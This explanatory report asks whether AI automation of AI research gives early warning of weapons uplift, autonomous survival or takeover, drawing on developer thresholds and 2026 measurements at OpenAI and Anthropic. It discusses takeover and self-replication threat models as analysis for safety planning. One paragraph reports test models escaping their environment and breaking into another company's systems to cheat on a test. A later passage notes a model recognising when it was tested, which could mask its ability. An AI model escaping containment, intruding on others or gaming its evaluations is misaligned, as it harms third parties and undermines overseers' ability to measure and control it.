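# Research automation as an early warning of other dangerous AI capabilities

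## What would make skill at AI research an early warning?

AI research is the scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems more capable, including developing ideas, writing code, running experiments, training models and interpreting results. Research automation means AI systems doing some or all of this work in place of people. AI companies want it because it would speed up their own work. Some of these companies, and a number of outside researchers, also treat it as a warning, because they think a system able to do AI research is probably close to having more plainly dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping human control. The warning is useful only if AI systems become skilled at research before they gain those abilities, and early enough for people to respond.

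### AI research as daily work

Research scientists and research engineers drive most of the research at the large AI companies. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes what each does. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, puzzle over unexpected results and decide which ideas get computing time. Research engineers write the code for experiments, monitor it for crashes, fix bugs, look for efficiency gains and assemble datasets.

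So far AI systems have helped most with engineering. One researcher at the workshop said that on well-chosen tasks a model could do in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. An employee of a leading AI company described using internal tools to generate about a thousand training environments, far more than he could have made himself. This is partial automation, with a person still choosing the task. In full automation, AI systems drive the whole process, including coming up with ideas and setting the direction of research. Toner and colleagues put these on the top two rungs of a four-rung ladder, above engineering and running experiments.

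The distance between partial and full automation is easy to underestimate. Suppose coding takes up half of a project's time and AI reduces that time to zero. The project now runs twice as fast, but better coding can't speed it up any further because the other half still takes as long as before. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Some workshop participants expected such bottlenecks to keep holding research back, while others expected faster progress to remove them. Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs and thought that data on those rungs might not appear until shortly before full automation, so a warning based on that data might come late.

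### The dangers, and how developers set thresholds for them

Weapons uplift is help from an AI system that makes people markedly more able to build or use chemical, biological or cyber weapons. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes one precise version, in which an AI system advises a person as well as a human expert would. The person has a college education and a moderate amount of time and money but no deep expertise, and the advice gives them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a potentially catastrophic weapon. (Karnofsky wrote this at the Carnegie Endowment and is married to the president of the AI company Anthropic.) Autonomous survival is an AI system's ability to keep itself running, copy itself and obtain resources without human consent. Takeover means AI systems gaining lasting control over decisions against the will of the people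 who now make them.

With weapons uplift, a human can supply the bad intention and the system need only be helpful. A takeover also requires that the system be disposed to act against people's wishes. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from a Washington think tank, points out that an obedient model can do great harm for a malicious user, while a disobedient one may be too weak to do any. A model can also be both capable and disobedient. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity test had got out of their isolated environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. Dangerous agency combines the ability to pursue goals over many steps with a disposition to do so beyond what anyone authorised. Tests of research skill give evidence about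 the ability but little about the disposition.

Developers turn these worries into thresholds, the levels of capability at which they say they need stronger safeguards. An evaluation tests how near a model is to a threshold. Under an if-then commitment, if a model has a given capability, the developer will either have specified safeguards in place or delay the model. Most evaluations are much easier than the dangerous task they represent, so a model that fails is probably far from the threshold, but a pass is only weak evidence that the model has reached it. Karnofsky therefore proposes "limit evals", the hardest tests anyone could run in practice, such as having a model guide an amateur through a safe laboratory task as difficult as making a weapon. Even a model that passed one might perform differently outside a controlled setting, so the date on which a model crosses a threshold is always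 partly a matter of judgement.

### Leading, coincident and lagging indicators

Economists have worked for decades on signals that are supposed to precede changes in the economy. The *Business Cycle Indicators Handbook*, published in 2001 by the Conference Board, the business research group that compiles the main American indexes, sorts economic series by when they turn relative to the business cycle. Coincident indicators, such as employment and production, move with the economy and so define the cycle. Leading indicators, such as housing permits and new orders, tend to turn earlier. Lagging indicators, such as the average length of unemployment, turn afterwards and help to confirm what has happened.

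Even a good leading indicator gives only a rough idea of when an event will happen. From 1959 on, the Conference Board's leading index turned down between eight and 20 months before each economic downturn. The index also gives false signals. In December 2022, the Board's article *Leading Economic Indicators and the Oncoming Recession* projected that a recession would begin around the end of that year or early in the next. None came, and in February 2024 the Board announced that the index no longer signalled one.

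An indicator is leading or trailing only relative to a particular event. Toner and colleagues class benchmarks of research skill as leading indicators of research automation, because a model has an ability before a company uses it. They class spending and hiring inside the companies as trailing indicators of the same event. Whether research automation itself gives early warning of weapons uplift or takeover is a separate question.

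### Lead time against preparation time

Call the date on which a model crosses the research threshold T_R, and the date on which a model crosses a given danger threshold T_D. The lead time is

L = T_D − T_R

and it is negative if the danger came first. Call the time needed to prepare m. The signal is useful if L is very likely to exceed m. If models cross the research threshold in January of one year and the weapons threshold 18 months later, then L is 18 months, which is enough for a safeguard that takes a year to build and too little for one that takes two. A comfortable average does not help much. If L is equally likely to be zero or four years, it averages two years, and a developer that needs one year will be caught out half the time.

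L depends on the danger and m on the safeguard. Drehmann and Juselius (2012), in *Improving EWIs for banking crises*, a draft on early warning indicators, put m for banking crises at no less than one and a half to two years, because data arrive late, officials watch a trend for a while before acting, and banks need time to comply. The AI safeguards on Karnofsky's list include models that reliably refuse dangerous requests, protection of a model's weights (the numbers that make it up) against theft, and a plan for detecting a model that seeks power for itself. He calls reliable refusal an open problem, with no guarantee of when it will be solved. If nobody yet knows how to build a safeguard, its m is unknown, and no lead time is certain to be enough.

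A missed warning is a danger that arrives with L smaller than m, including whenever L is negative. A false alarm occurs when AI crosses the research threshold but no danger follows within a stated period. The Bank for International Settlements' *What do EWIs tell us?* (2018) uses three years for banking crises. The cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, since a signal that comes six years early counts as false even if the danger does arrive. But warnings that come too early are still a problem, because people tire of expensive precautions while nothing happens.

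Raising the threshold for a warning reduces false alarms but risks missing more real events. *Early warning indicators of banking crises* (2018) shows this with British data on how far lending, relative to national output, had risen above its long-run trend. An alarm set at a gap of 9 catches the crises of 1991 and 2007 but also gives some false alarms. A threshold above 11.5 misses the 2007 crisis, while one below 9 gives more false alarms without catching any more crises.

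How much error is tolerable depends on costs, and Drehmann and Juselius work this out. Let p be the probability of a crisis, C its cost, e the share of that cost which a precaution would prevent, and K the cost of the precaution. With no informative signal, the precaution is worth taking all the time if

K < p × e × C.

With p at 10 per cent and e at one half, that means any precaution costing less than 5 per cent of the damage. Karnofsky arrives at much the same place without the algebra: where safeguards are quick and cheap, developers should just adopt them, and if-then commitments are for the costly ones. Early warnings earn their keep only there. For a costly precaution, it pays to make the alarm more sensitive as long as each extra point on the false-alarm rate adds at least

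(1 − p)/p × K/(eC − K)

points to the share of crises caught. Keep the same p and e, and let the precaution cost a tenth of the damage. The figure is then 2.25. As C grows it falls towards zero, so someone who takes the possibility of extinction seriously should put up with a great many false alarms.

### Three ways the signal could work

Banking economists can check their indicators against past crises, although even the best-covered indicator in the 2018 study was tested on only 30. AI has no such record, because each danger threshold is crossed for the first time only once. Until that happens, trusting research skill as a warning requires a reason to expect it to appear before the dangerous capability. There are three possible reasons, and they support different lead times.

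Developers may build research skill first. Karnofsky sees some reason to expect skill at AI research to emerge before skill at research in general, because developers are especially likely to be training their models for it. For the same reason, it might emerge before some of the dangerous abilities. The order would then depend on what companies choose to train for, and could change with their priorities. This argument is also stronger for some dangers than for others. According to CSIS, training favours skills that are easy to check, especially coding, and this is partly why cyber threats have grown faster than biological ones. Training that makes a model good at research engineering is therefore likely to make it good at breaking into computers at about the same time. A long warning is more plausible for biology, where the need for laboratories and materials is still an obstacle.

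Research skill could also be something the dangerous capability requires. A system trying to survive on computers it had no permission to use would have to debug, plan and recover from surprises over many steps, and AI research requires all of these abilities. If the danger cannot occur without research skill, L cannot be negative, though it can be zero if research skill is the last requirement to be met. But a model probably wouldn't need any skill at AI research to advise a novice on growing a pathogen.

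Research automation could also cause the danger. AI systems would speed up the development of their successors, which would speed it up further, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and the successors would have the dangerous abilities. Research automation would then come before any danger that arises this way, though dangers could also arise in other ways. But the same acceleration would shorten the lead time. According to Toner and colleagues, if systems that can automate AI research need large amounts of new data, or slow trial and error, before they do well in other fields, there will be a lag in which governments could act. If the systems can learn new fields from little data, there may be hardly any lag.

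None of the three has to hold. If a general rise in ability improves research skill and the dangerous skills at the same time, research skill is a coincident indicator, and L will be short even if the two are strongly correlated.

### The order depends on where the bars are

"AI research" and "weapons uplift" each cover a wide range of ability, and the choice of bar within each range can reverse the order. Take an invented history. Models give useful everyday help with coding in year 1 and useful written advice on weapons in year 3. They automate AI research fully in year 5, and in year 6 they can guide a novice through the laboratory work to a finished weapon. The lead times, in years, are:

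| Research bar | Weapons bar: written advice (year 3) | Weapons bar: finished weapon (year 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Coding help (year 1) | +2 | +5 |
| Full automation (year 5) | −2 | +1 |

All four figures describe the same systems, so research skill could be said to have come first or second, depending on which bars are used. The gap between the two weapons bars is real. CSIS cites one study in which a model greatly improved non-experts' written protocols for recovering a virus, and a laboratory trial in which models made no significant difference to whether people completed the work. A low research bar gives more lead time, but a warning triggered by coding help comes years early, and few developers would keep up costly safeguards for that long.

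### A danger in itself

Research automation is also worth watching because it carries risks of its own, whatever order dangerous capabilities arrive in. According to Toner and colleagues, it leaves people understanding and controlling less of the research, with less time to respond to what it produces. Karnofsky estimated in 2024 that the top research teams had at most a few hundred people each, and that a model able to stand in for them could add the equivalent of hundreds of thousands more. A lead of a few months over rivals might then become a very large one, and a state that had fallen behind could catch up by stealing a copy of the model.

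If weapons uplift arrives two years before research automation, the research threshold gives no warning of it. A developer would still want strong safeguards in place by that threshold, because oversight decreases there and progress may speed up. Conversely, Karnofsky argues that research skill would deserve testing as an early sign of wider research ability even if the feedback loop posed no risk. These two reasons for the threshold overlap only where research automation brings on the other dangers by speeding up progress. A developer relying on the threshold for warning has to show that L exceeds m, while one worried about the automation itself needs its safeguards ready by T_R.

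## Why might AI research be automated before other dangerous abilities appear?

Karnofsky gave several reasons to expect AI systems to become good at AI research early. They take up only a few sentences of his 2024 paper, which he called a sketch, and he left possible objections unanswered. Spelled out, his premises are:

1. AI developers are especially likely to be training their models to do AI research.
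2. Experiments in AI research give results relatively quickly.
3. The work needs relatively little physical presence.
4. Skill at AI research could be easier to test than skill at other kinds of research.
5. Success at AI research would indicate a general ability to solve problems, recover when things go wrong and coordinate.

Only training, feedback and physical presence are reasons to expect AI research skill to appear early. The ease of testing this skill is a reason to measure it, and its link with general problem-solving is a reason to care about the results.

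### What Karnofsky claims

Karnofsky saw "some reason" to expect AI to become skilled at AI research before it became skilled at research in other fields, such as robotics and surveillance. He did not claim that this would happen before AI could help with weapons.

His list of thresholds supports this reading. He proposed six: two for chemical and biological weapons, two for cyberattacks, one for persuasion and one for AI research. He left out some dangerous abilities, such as research in other fields, because another threshold looked like a good proxy or early warning for them. If he had thought AI research gave reliable warning of uplift in weapons and cyberattacks, he could have dropped those four thresholds for the same reason, but he kept them.

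He also set the threshold for AI research very high. A model crosses it by doing all the work of the main research teams at a top AI company for a similar total cost, or by making AI progress dramatically faster than it was in 2022–2024. The basic weapons threshold looks easier to cross, because a model has to advise a novice only as well as a human expert would. To cross the more advanced weapons threshold, a model would have to raise several moderately resourced state programmes to the level that a well-funded team of top experts could reach in 2023. Developing weapons at that level is research in another field, so Karnofsky's argument does apply to it, and skill at AI research might give some warning.

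Karnofsky disclosed a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through his spouse, and Anthropic uses similar reasoning in its safety framework. That is a good reason to test the premises one by one.

### What developers train for

People at AI companies have good reasons to use their models for their own research. Toner and colleagues note that these researchers know what their models do well and can choose tasks that suit them. They also know AI research better than any other use, so they tend to develop and test models with it in mind. Their companies can gather data on their own research much more easily than on other industries. *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that the first AI systems able to replace remote workers may be expensive to run. Companies would then use them where human salaries are highest, and AI researchers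 earn a great deal. Regulations also reserve some work in other fields for humans, but little AI research.

These are all reasons to expect AI research to be automated before robotics. They give less reason to expect it before AI can help people make weapons, because a model can become a useful adviser on weapons without anyone training it to be one. A company that trains a model to help biology students and chemists is also teaching it much of what a weapon-maker would want to know.

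Training AI systems to do research may also give them some of the skills needed for autonomous survival. Toner and colleagues count setting up and managing computer clusters as part of the engineering side of AI research, and a system trying to keep itself running on rented or stolen machines would have to do much the same.

### Fast feedback

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a program grades the attempt, and training makes successful approaches more likely. Quick grading allows many attempts. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) point out in *How to fully automate software engineering* that it is easy to grade whether code passes existing tests. It is much harder to grade whether the code will be easy to maintain, or whether a model has understood a customer who doesn't quite know what they want.

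Redwood Research's 2026 *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* ("SWE" is software engineering) forecasts that by the end of 2026 AI systems will succeed half the time at some software tasks that would take a person years or even decades. This applies only to tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need little originality. Its author expects that research as a whole will probably take longer to automate, and puts the chance of full research automation by the end of 2028 at a bit below 30 per cent.

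Hacking also benefits from fast feedback, because a computer can check immediately whether a break-in worked. Karnofsky himself thought that finding and exploiting software flaws was arguably well suited to language models. An attacker can also skip the slower parts of research, such as deciding which ideas deserve a large experiment. By this reasoning, dangerous hacking should arrive with or before research automation.

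Dangerous abilities differ more in how many mistakes they allow. According to the Forum post, scientific progress depends on the best ideas and bad ones do little harm, so a brilliant but unreliable model could be valuable in research long before anyone would let it perform surgery. Attackers, too, can often fail many times and keep trying. But a system hiding on someone else's computers may get no second chance once an administrator notices it, and a failed takeover would put people on their guard. If AI systems become brilliant before they become reliable, they should be able to do research before they can survive on their own or take over.

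### No laboratory needed

The need for physical work holds back automation in many sciences. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for six of the 14 tasks that make up a medical scientist's job, including only one of the five most important. The other tasks included handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples. AI research involves almost no such physical work, which supports Karnofsky's expectation that it will be automated before biology.

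Advising a weapon-maker doesn't require a body either. Karnofsky imagines an expert helping a novice remotely through messages, pictures and video while the novice does the laboratory work. An AI system in the expert's place would have to see from a photograph what had gone wrong and explain how to fix it. The novice's clumsiness could still delay the weapon, however good the AI system was at research.

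Autonomous survival also happens largely on computers, at least at first. Takeover probably requires physical work too. People run the power stations and chip factories that AI systems depend on, and to keep lasting control, a system would need robots or cooperative humans to run them. This premise therefore gives a clearer reason to expect research skill before takeover ability than before the other two dangers.

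### Ease of testing is not priority in time

Karnofsky is right that weapons uplift is awkward to test. Even the safe laboratory tasks he proposes as substitutes require volunteers, equipment and time. To test AI research ability, developers can use existing benchmarks and their own staff's everyday tasks.

But a quick test can make an ability look early when it isn't. Suppose a model gains research skill and the ability to provide weapons uplift on the same day, 1 June. The research test takes two weeks, while the laboratory trial for weapons uplift takes eight months to recruit for, run and analyse. The developer will record research skill in mid-June and weapons uplift the following February, an apparent lead time of seven and a half months when the true lead time is zero. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) compares using benchmarks to predict job automation to "searching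 under the streetlight", after the old joke about a man who looks for his keys where the light is good.

A quick test can still be useful if the two abilities rise together, because the research result in June would then give the developer months more notice than the laboratory trial would. But the research test can't show that they rise together, so the developer would need other evidence for that.

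### Narrow training and general ability

Karnofsky thought it would be helpful to know whether AI models working together could carry out projects that involve many steps, creativity and unexpected problems. A system that could do this in AI research might also be able to do it for a criminal or in pursuit of its own goals.

If research skill comes early because developers train hard for it, it may be weak evidence of what a model can do elsewhere. If it instead reflects a general ability to solve problems, it will appear at about the same time as the other dangerous abilities and give no advance warning. Research skill can provide a warning that is both early and informative if it depends on general abilities that the other dangerous abilities also require, and if those abilities require something further that takes time to acquire.

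Experts at the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe disagreed about how readily skill at AI research would carry over to other fields. In 2025 Erdil and colleagues wrote that reinforcement learning tended to produce models that were very good at the tasks they had practised but did not carry the skill over well to unfamiliar ones. They attributed this to a shortage of varied training tasks and expected richer tasks to produce more general ability. If they are right, the lead time would shrink as training improved.

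### Judgement, computing power and long experiments

AI research also has slow parts. Karnofsky concedes that many of its most important tasks are hard to assess without months of work and a large computing budget. Much of the work is also what Toner and colleagues call "messy", meaning that the goal is vague, the worker needs a lot of background, other people are involved, and success is hard to measure. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a March 2026 post by a researcher at METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, reports great progress on cleaner tasks. According to the post, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and agents had written a web browser and a compiler from clear specifications. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recorded in July, still lists the gap between clean and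 messy work among the four biggest unresolved questions in AI forecasting.

Limited computing power affects a different part of the argument. Even a perfect automated researcher has to run experiments, and if computing power stays fixed, extra thinking eventually stops helping. Erdil and Barnett use an economist's measure of how easily one input can replace another, the elasticity of substitution, written σ. Let E be research effort and C the computing power for experiments, both set to 1 today. If the two matter equally, a standard formula for research output is

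Q = (½E^r + ½C^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ.

With σ at 0.7, the estimate they quote for labour and capital in American manufacturing, r is about −0.43. If C stays at 1, Q approaches a limit of about 5 as E grows. Unlimited automated researchers would therefore make research only about five times as fast unless they got more computers.

Nobody knows whether 0.7 is right for AI. In a 2025 interview with Erdil and Besiroglu, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel cited an informal survey in which AI researchers said that with a thirtieth of their computing power they would still make about a third of their usual progress. With C = 1/30, the formula gives about a tenth, so the researchers think computing power matters less than the formula implies. Erdil replied that one researcher with little computing power still benefits from the discoveries of others who have a lot, and that nobody has seen a whole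 industry work with only a thirtieth of its computing power.

A model can cross Karnofsky's research threshold either by doing all of a research team's work or by dramatically accelerating progress. Poor judgement would stop a model from doing all of the team's work. A shortage of computing power would not stop it from doing that work, but could prevent the acceleration. AI systems might therefore be able to replace researchers years before progress speeds up much, so the two ways of crossing the threshold would give quite different lead times.

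### The case that broad automation comes first

Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who worked at the forecasting group Epoch AI before founding the company Mechanize with Barnett, doubt that AI research will be automated early. The longest statement of this view is the Epoch AI essay by Erdil and Barnett, which makes two claims.

One objection is that companies would profit more from training models to automate ordinary work than to automate research. By the essay's estimate, research and development accounted for only about 20 per cent of the growth in American labour productivity since 1988, so most of the economic gain from AI should come from automating ordinary work. Critics have disputed these figures. Even if the figures are right, they don't show which ability will come first, because an activity can be a small part of the economy and still be easy to automate.

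Erdil and Barnett also argue that AI systems will take over a large share of more routine jobs before they can do a full research job, which requires operating ordinary software, coordinating with colleagues and keeping a long project on course. Their evidence is better for medical science than for AI research, since the medical scientist's job is hard to automate partly because of laboratory work that AI researchers don't do. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) writes that automating AI research should not be much easier than automating remote work in general, because real workplaces are messy. His median estimate for automating remote work was about 20 years. He also admitted that his arguments against a rapid software-driven acceleration were "not very strong", and estimated about a 10 per cent chance over the following decade of a tenfold speed-up that lasts at least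 a few months, with little growth in computing power.

Besiroglu told Patel that talking about an "intelligence explosion" is like calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". (Patel disclosed that he had invested in Mechanize.) Engines mattered, but so did changes in farming, transport, law and finance, and Besiroglu expects AI to transform the economy through a similar mix of changes. Erdil expected AI systems to be able to do everything a remote worker can do around 2045, and Besiroglu perhaps five years sooner. Besiroglu also named things that would change his mind, including a system that could finish an unfamiliar new video game without having seen a guide to it.

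In May 2025 the two men and Barnett refined the argument about order. They wrote that software engineering might be "one of the first, yet also one of the last" office jobs to be automated. They expected AI systems to write most code soon, just as compilers already write nearly all machine code. But they argued that replacing engineers entirely would require a system that could do almost anything a person can do at a computer, and that by then AI would probably have taken over much other office work. Mechanize sells the training environments that it says such systems need, so its founders have a commercial interest in the idea that a lot of this work remains. There is little evidence that either man has since changed his mind. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?*, which follows forecasts to April 2026, singles out Besiroglu as an exception to the general move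 towards earlier dates between 2023 and 2025, and reports no later revision by either man. Every forecaster it follows who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved to an earlier date.

Karnofsky and his critics could both be right, because the same job can be among the first to be partly automated and the last to be fully automated. AI may automate coding and running experiments early, for the reasons Karnofsky gives, but automate all of research late, for the reasons Erdil and Besiroglu give. Weapons advice and hacking require much less than a whole job, so AI could become capable of both in between. In that case, full research automation would give no warning of them. People would still be warned before a takeover by the disruption of ordinary jobs, which the Epoch essay predicts will be widespread and obvious.

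### What each premise predicts

In the table, each premise is considered separately and assumed to be true. "Research" means full research automation, where AI systems can do all of a research team's work.

| Premise | Weapons uplift | Autonomous survival | Takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers train for AI research | Research before advanced biological weapons; no clear order for basic advice; hacking at about the same time | At about the same time, because the engineering skills overlap | Research first |
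| Feedback is fast | Hacking with research or before it; reliable laboratory guidance after | Research first, because one mistake can end an attempt to hide | Research first, because a system can't practise takeover |
| Little physical presence is needed | No order, because a person does the laboratory work and hacking needs none | No order | Research first, if lasting control depends on factories and power |
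| Research is easier to test | Tests show research first even if the abilities arrive together | The same | The same |
| Research skill shows general ability | At about the same time | At about the same time | At about the same time for ability; no prediction about disposition |
| Broad automation comes first | Weapons uplift first | At about the same time, because both need long independent work | After visible disruption of ordinary jobs |

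Weapons uplift offers the clearest test. If models could guide novices to biological weapons, or carry out dangerous hacking, while people were still doing much of the research at AI companies, research automation did not give warning of those dangers. That would not refute Karnofsky, whose claim would fail only if AI systems automated research in fields such as robotics or biology before they automated AI research. For autonomous survival, the premises about training and fast feedback predict different orders, so the dates can help show which premise matters more. Each comparison has to use the dates when models gained the abilities, as far as anyone can establish them, because the dates when developers finished testing would bias the comparison towards research automation coming first.

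## When did AI systems become able to do AI research?

By November 2026 AI systems were doing a great deal of AI research under human direction, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic claimed that AI could do all of it. The date of the warning, T_R, depends on how much research a model has to do before it counts. If useful help with engineering is enough, the warning came by July 2025, when, according to Toner and colleagues, many technical staff at the leading companies were already spending much of their time with AI tools. If a model has to replace the researchers, the warning has not come yet. The thresholds in OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety policies fall between these extremes.

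### Where the two companies set the bar

OpenAI rates the dangers of its models under a policy called the Preparedness Framework, which has two levels for AI self-improvement. In the April 2025 version, a model is at High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. A model is at Critical if it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI would accept as a sign of this either an AI research scientist of superhuman ability (a leading indicator) or a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months (a lagging indicator).

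Anthropic has a single threshold. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets it at models that can fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI. For now Anthropic tests only for AI research. Its models cross the threshold in either of two ways:

1. They could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost.
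2. Anthropic sees or expects AI progress at twice the pace it would otherwise predict, and twice the fastest pace it has observed over at least three model generations without much help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation explains much of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or computing power, so that progress is likely to accelerate further.

Doubling the pace of AI progress means making two normal years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so the effective scale of training grows ninefold. At double the pace, it would have to grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year. Making every researcher twice as productive might not be enough to achieve this, because doubling research input does not necessarily double the output.

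OpenAI and Anthropic define their thresholds differently. OpenAI's High level requires a model that can serve as a good assistant to every researcher, while Anthropic's first test requires one that can replace them all. Anthropic's threshold for speed is lower than OpenAI's Critical level, which requires progress five times as fast as in 2024. A model could therefore cross Anthropic's threshold by speeding up progress and still be well short of Critical.

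Anthropic has also changed its threshold for AI research, which it added in October 2024. In March 2025 it split the threshold into a lower level, for models that could fully automate entry-level research work, and a higher level, for dramatic acceleration. Version 3.4 of its policy has no entry-level threshold, although Anthropic writes that earlier or more easily measured thresholds may be sensible. In April 2026 the company reworded the remaining threshold, with some changes of substance, to bring it closer to what it had meant.

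The July rewording settled the harder question of whether AI tools meet the threshold if they only offset a slowdown. For example, progress might have fallen to half its old pace as easy discoveries ran out, had AI tools not kept it at the old pace. The tools would have doubled the pace compared with a world without them, but progress would be no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this would not count, because the two effects might continue to cancel out. It wants the threshold to catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and admits that this has been difficult to define. The new wording has a weakness as a warning of other dangers, because AI systems could be doing a large share of the research without triggering the second test.

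### What OpenAI's agents finish alone

OpenAI published two sets of measurements in the autumn of 2026. In September, in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), it announced that it had an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents (AI systems that work through a task over many steps) were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in OpenAI's research organisation. Before June, they worked less than the humans did.

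Hours of agent work are easy to count but are a poor measure of research progress. OpenAI's researchers were also running more experiments per person than at any time since records began in January 2025, but they had much more computing power. High-level planning was still a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

Success rates are better evidence. OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, estimates how often agents finished the tasks researchers gave them on their own. On tasks that would have taken a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether the agent had succeeded, and left out cases with an uncertain outcome.

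In October, a month after OpenAI announced the intern, agents were finishing only about a third of day-long tasks without help. This is compatible with OpenAI's announcement because an intern works under direction. In the September data, humans had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI's definition also sets no success rate, so a system that completes some multi-day tasks with help would meet it.

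Success rates varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35 per cent of those that involved launching them, and 25 per cent of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. An article on the Russian technology site iXBT, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), adds rates of 72 per cent for answering technical questions and 29 per cent for building the environments in which models are trained and tested. Some of the lowest rates are therefore in software engineering, the part of AI research that people usually expect AI to take over first.

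These differences also make the overall trend hard to interpret. Suppose that agents always succeed at 79 per cent of monitoring tasks and 25 per cent of coding tasks. If monitoring grows from 10 to 40 per cent of their work, their overall success rate still climbs from about 30 to about 47 per cent. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of the improvement in its agents' success rate. But OpenAI also noticed in September that researchers were delegating longer and more high-level tasks, which would hold the success rate down even as the models got better.

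OpenAI also asked its researchers where the main ideas behind its models had come from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, they credited people with every core idea they named and said the models had helped implement those ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, researchers working on pre-training (the first and largest stage of training) described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was his own but had worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all of the ideas. This is a small set of recollections, but it suggests that by late 2026 AI had begun to contribute ideas in at least one area, and coming up with ideas is the part of research that benchmarks cover worst.

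### The rating of GPT-6.2 Astra

GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model that OpenAI has deployed outside the company with a rating of High for self-improvement. GPT-6.2 Sol, which came out with it, did not reach that level. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews AI companies' safety documents on his blog thezvi, lists the five tests in OpenAI's system card, the document it published with the models. They ask a model to:

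- find out why a real OpenAI experiment failed, using its code and logs;
- write a small program that does a calculation on an OpenAI chip faster than an existing program;
- shorten the time it takes to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy;
- improve an already trained model at a particular task, within a fixed budget of time and computing power;
- build a model for a machine learning competition, for ranking against reference solutions.

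In each test, the model is given a problem with a definite answer or score. Such tests suit the High level, which is about engineering help, but give little evidence on whether a model could decide what to research. It is unclear which test, if any, was decisive. Mowshowitz was most struck by the result on training a small language model, which he called a huge jump. He thought the five tests were good enough only when combined with OpenAI's experience of using the model internally.

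A survey comes closer to OpenAI's definition of High. According to Infobae, 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers said they would rather work with the company's latest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. OpenAI wrote nearly the same comparison into the framework in 2025. But the sample was small, and the researchers were judging their own employer's product.

AI systems reached High by November 2026 at the latest, and possibly earlier. OpenAI's claim covers only models that it deploys externally. AI companies often use new models in their own research before releasing them, so a model inside OpenAI could have reached High weeks or months before the public heard of one. Tests may also understate what models can do. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested, and a model that recognises a test may not show its full ability.

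### How much faster Anthropic's models are improving

In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that its AI model, Claude, had led 26 per cent of the company's research in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Claude still worked under human supervision when it led research, and Anthropic based the estimate on ratings made by its own models.

METR is a stronger source. It sent staff into Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and published the results on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The news site Bot Mutiny describes the method in *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, who held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic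 supplied free use of its models.

METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, scores for Anthropic's models had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to the passage quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. After weighing the other evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though a true figure near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it.

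Press accounts differ on the comparison period. The baseline for the rate runs from March 2024 to October 2025, but NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR comparing the past year with October 2023 to October 2025. Both seem to describe the same result, which is that Anthropic had made about two years' worth of its earlier progress in one year.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of it. On the simplest reading, AI accounted for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase in pace, and without AI the pace would have been about 1.2 times the old one. The 80 per cent figure is a very uncertain judgement, and METR thought other factors had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025.

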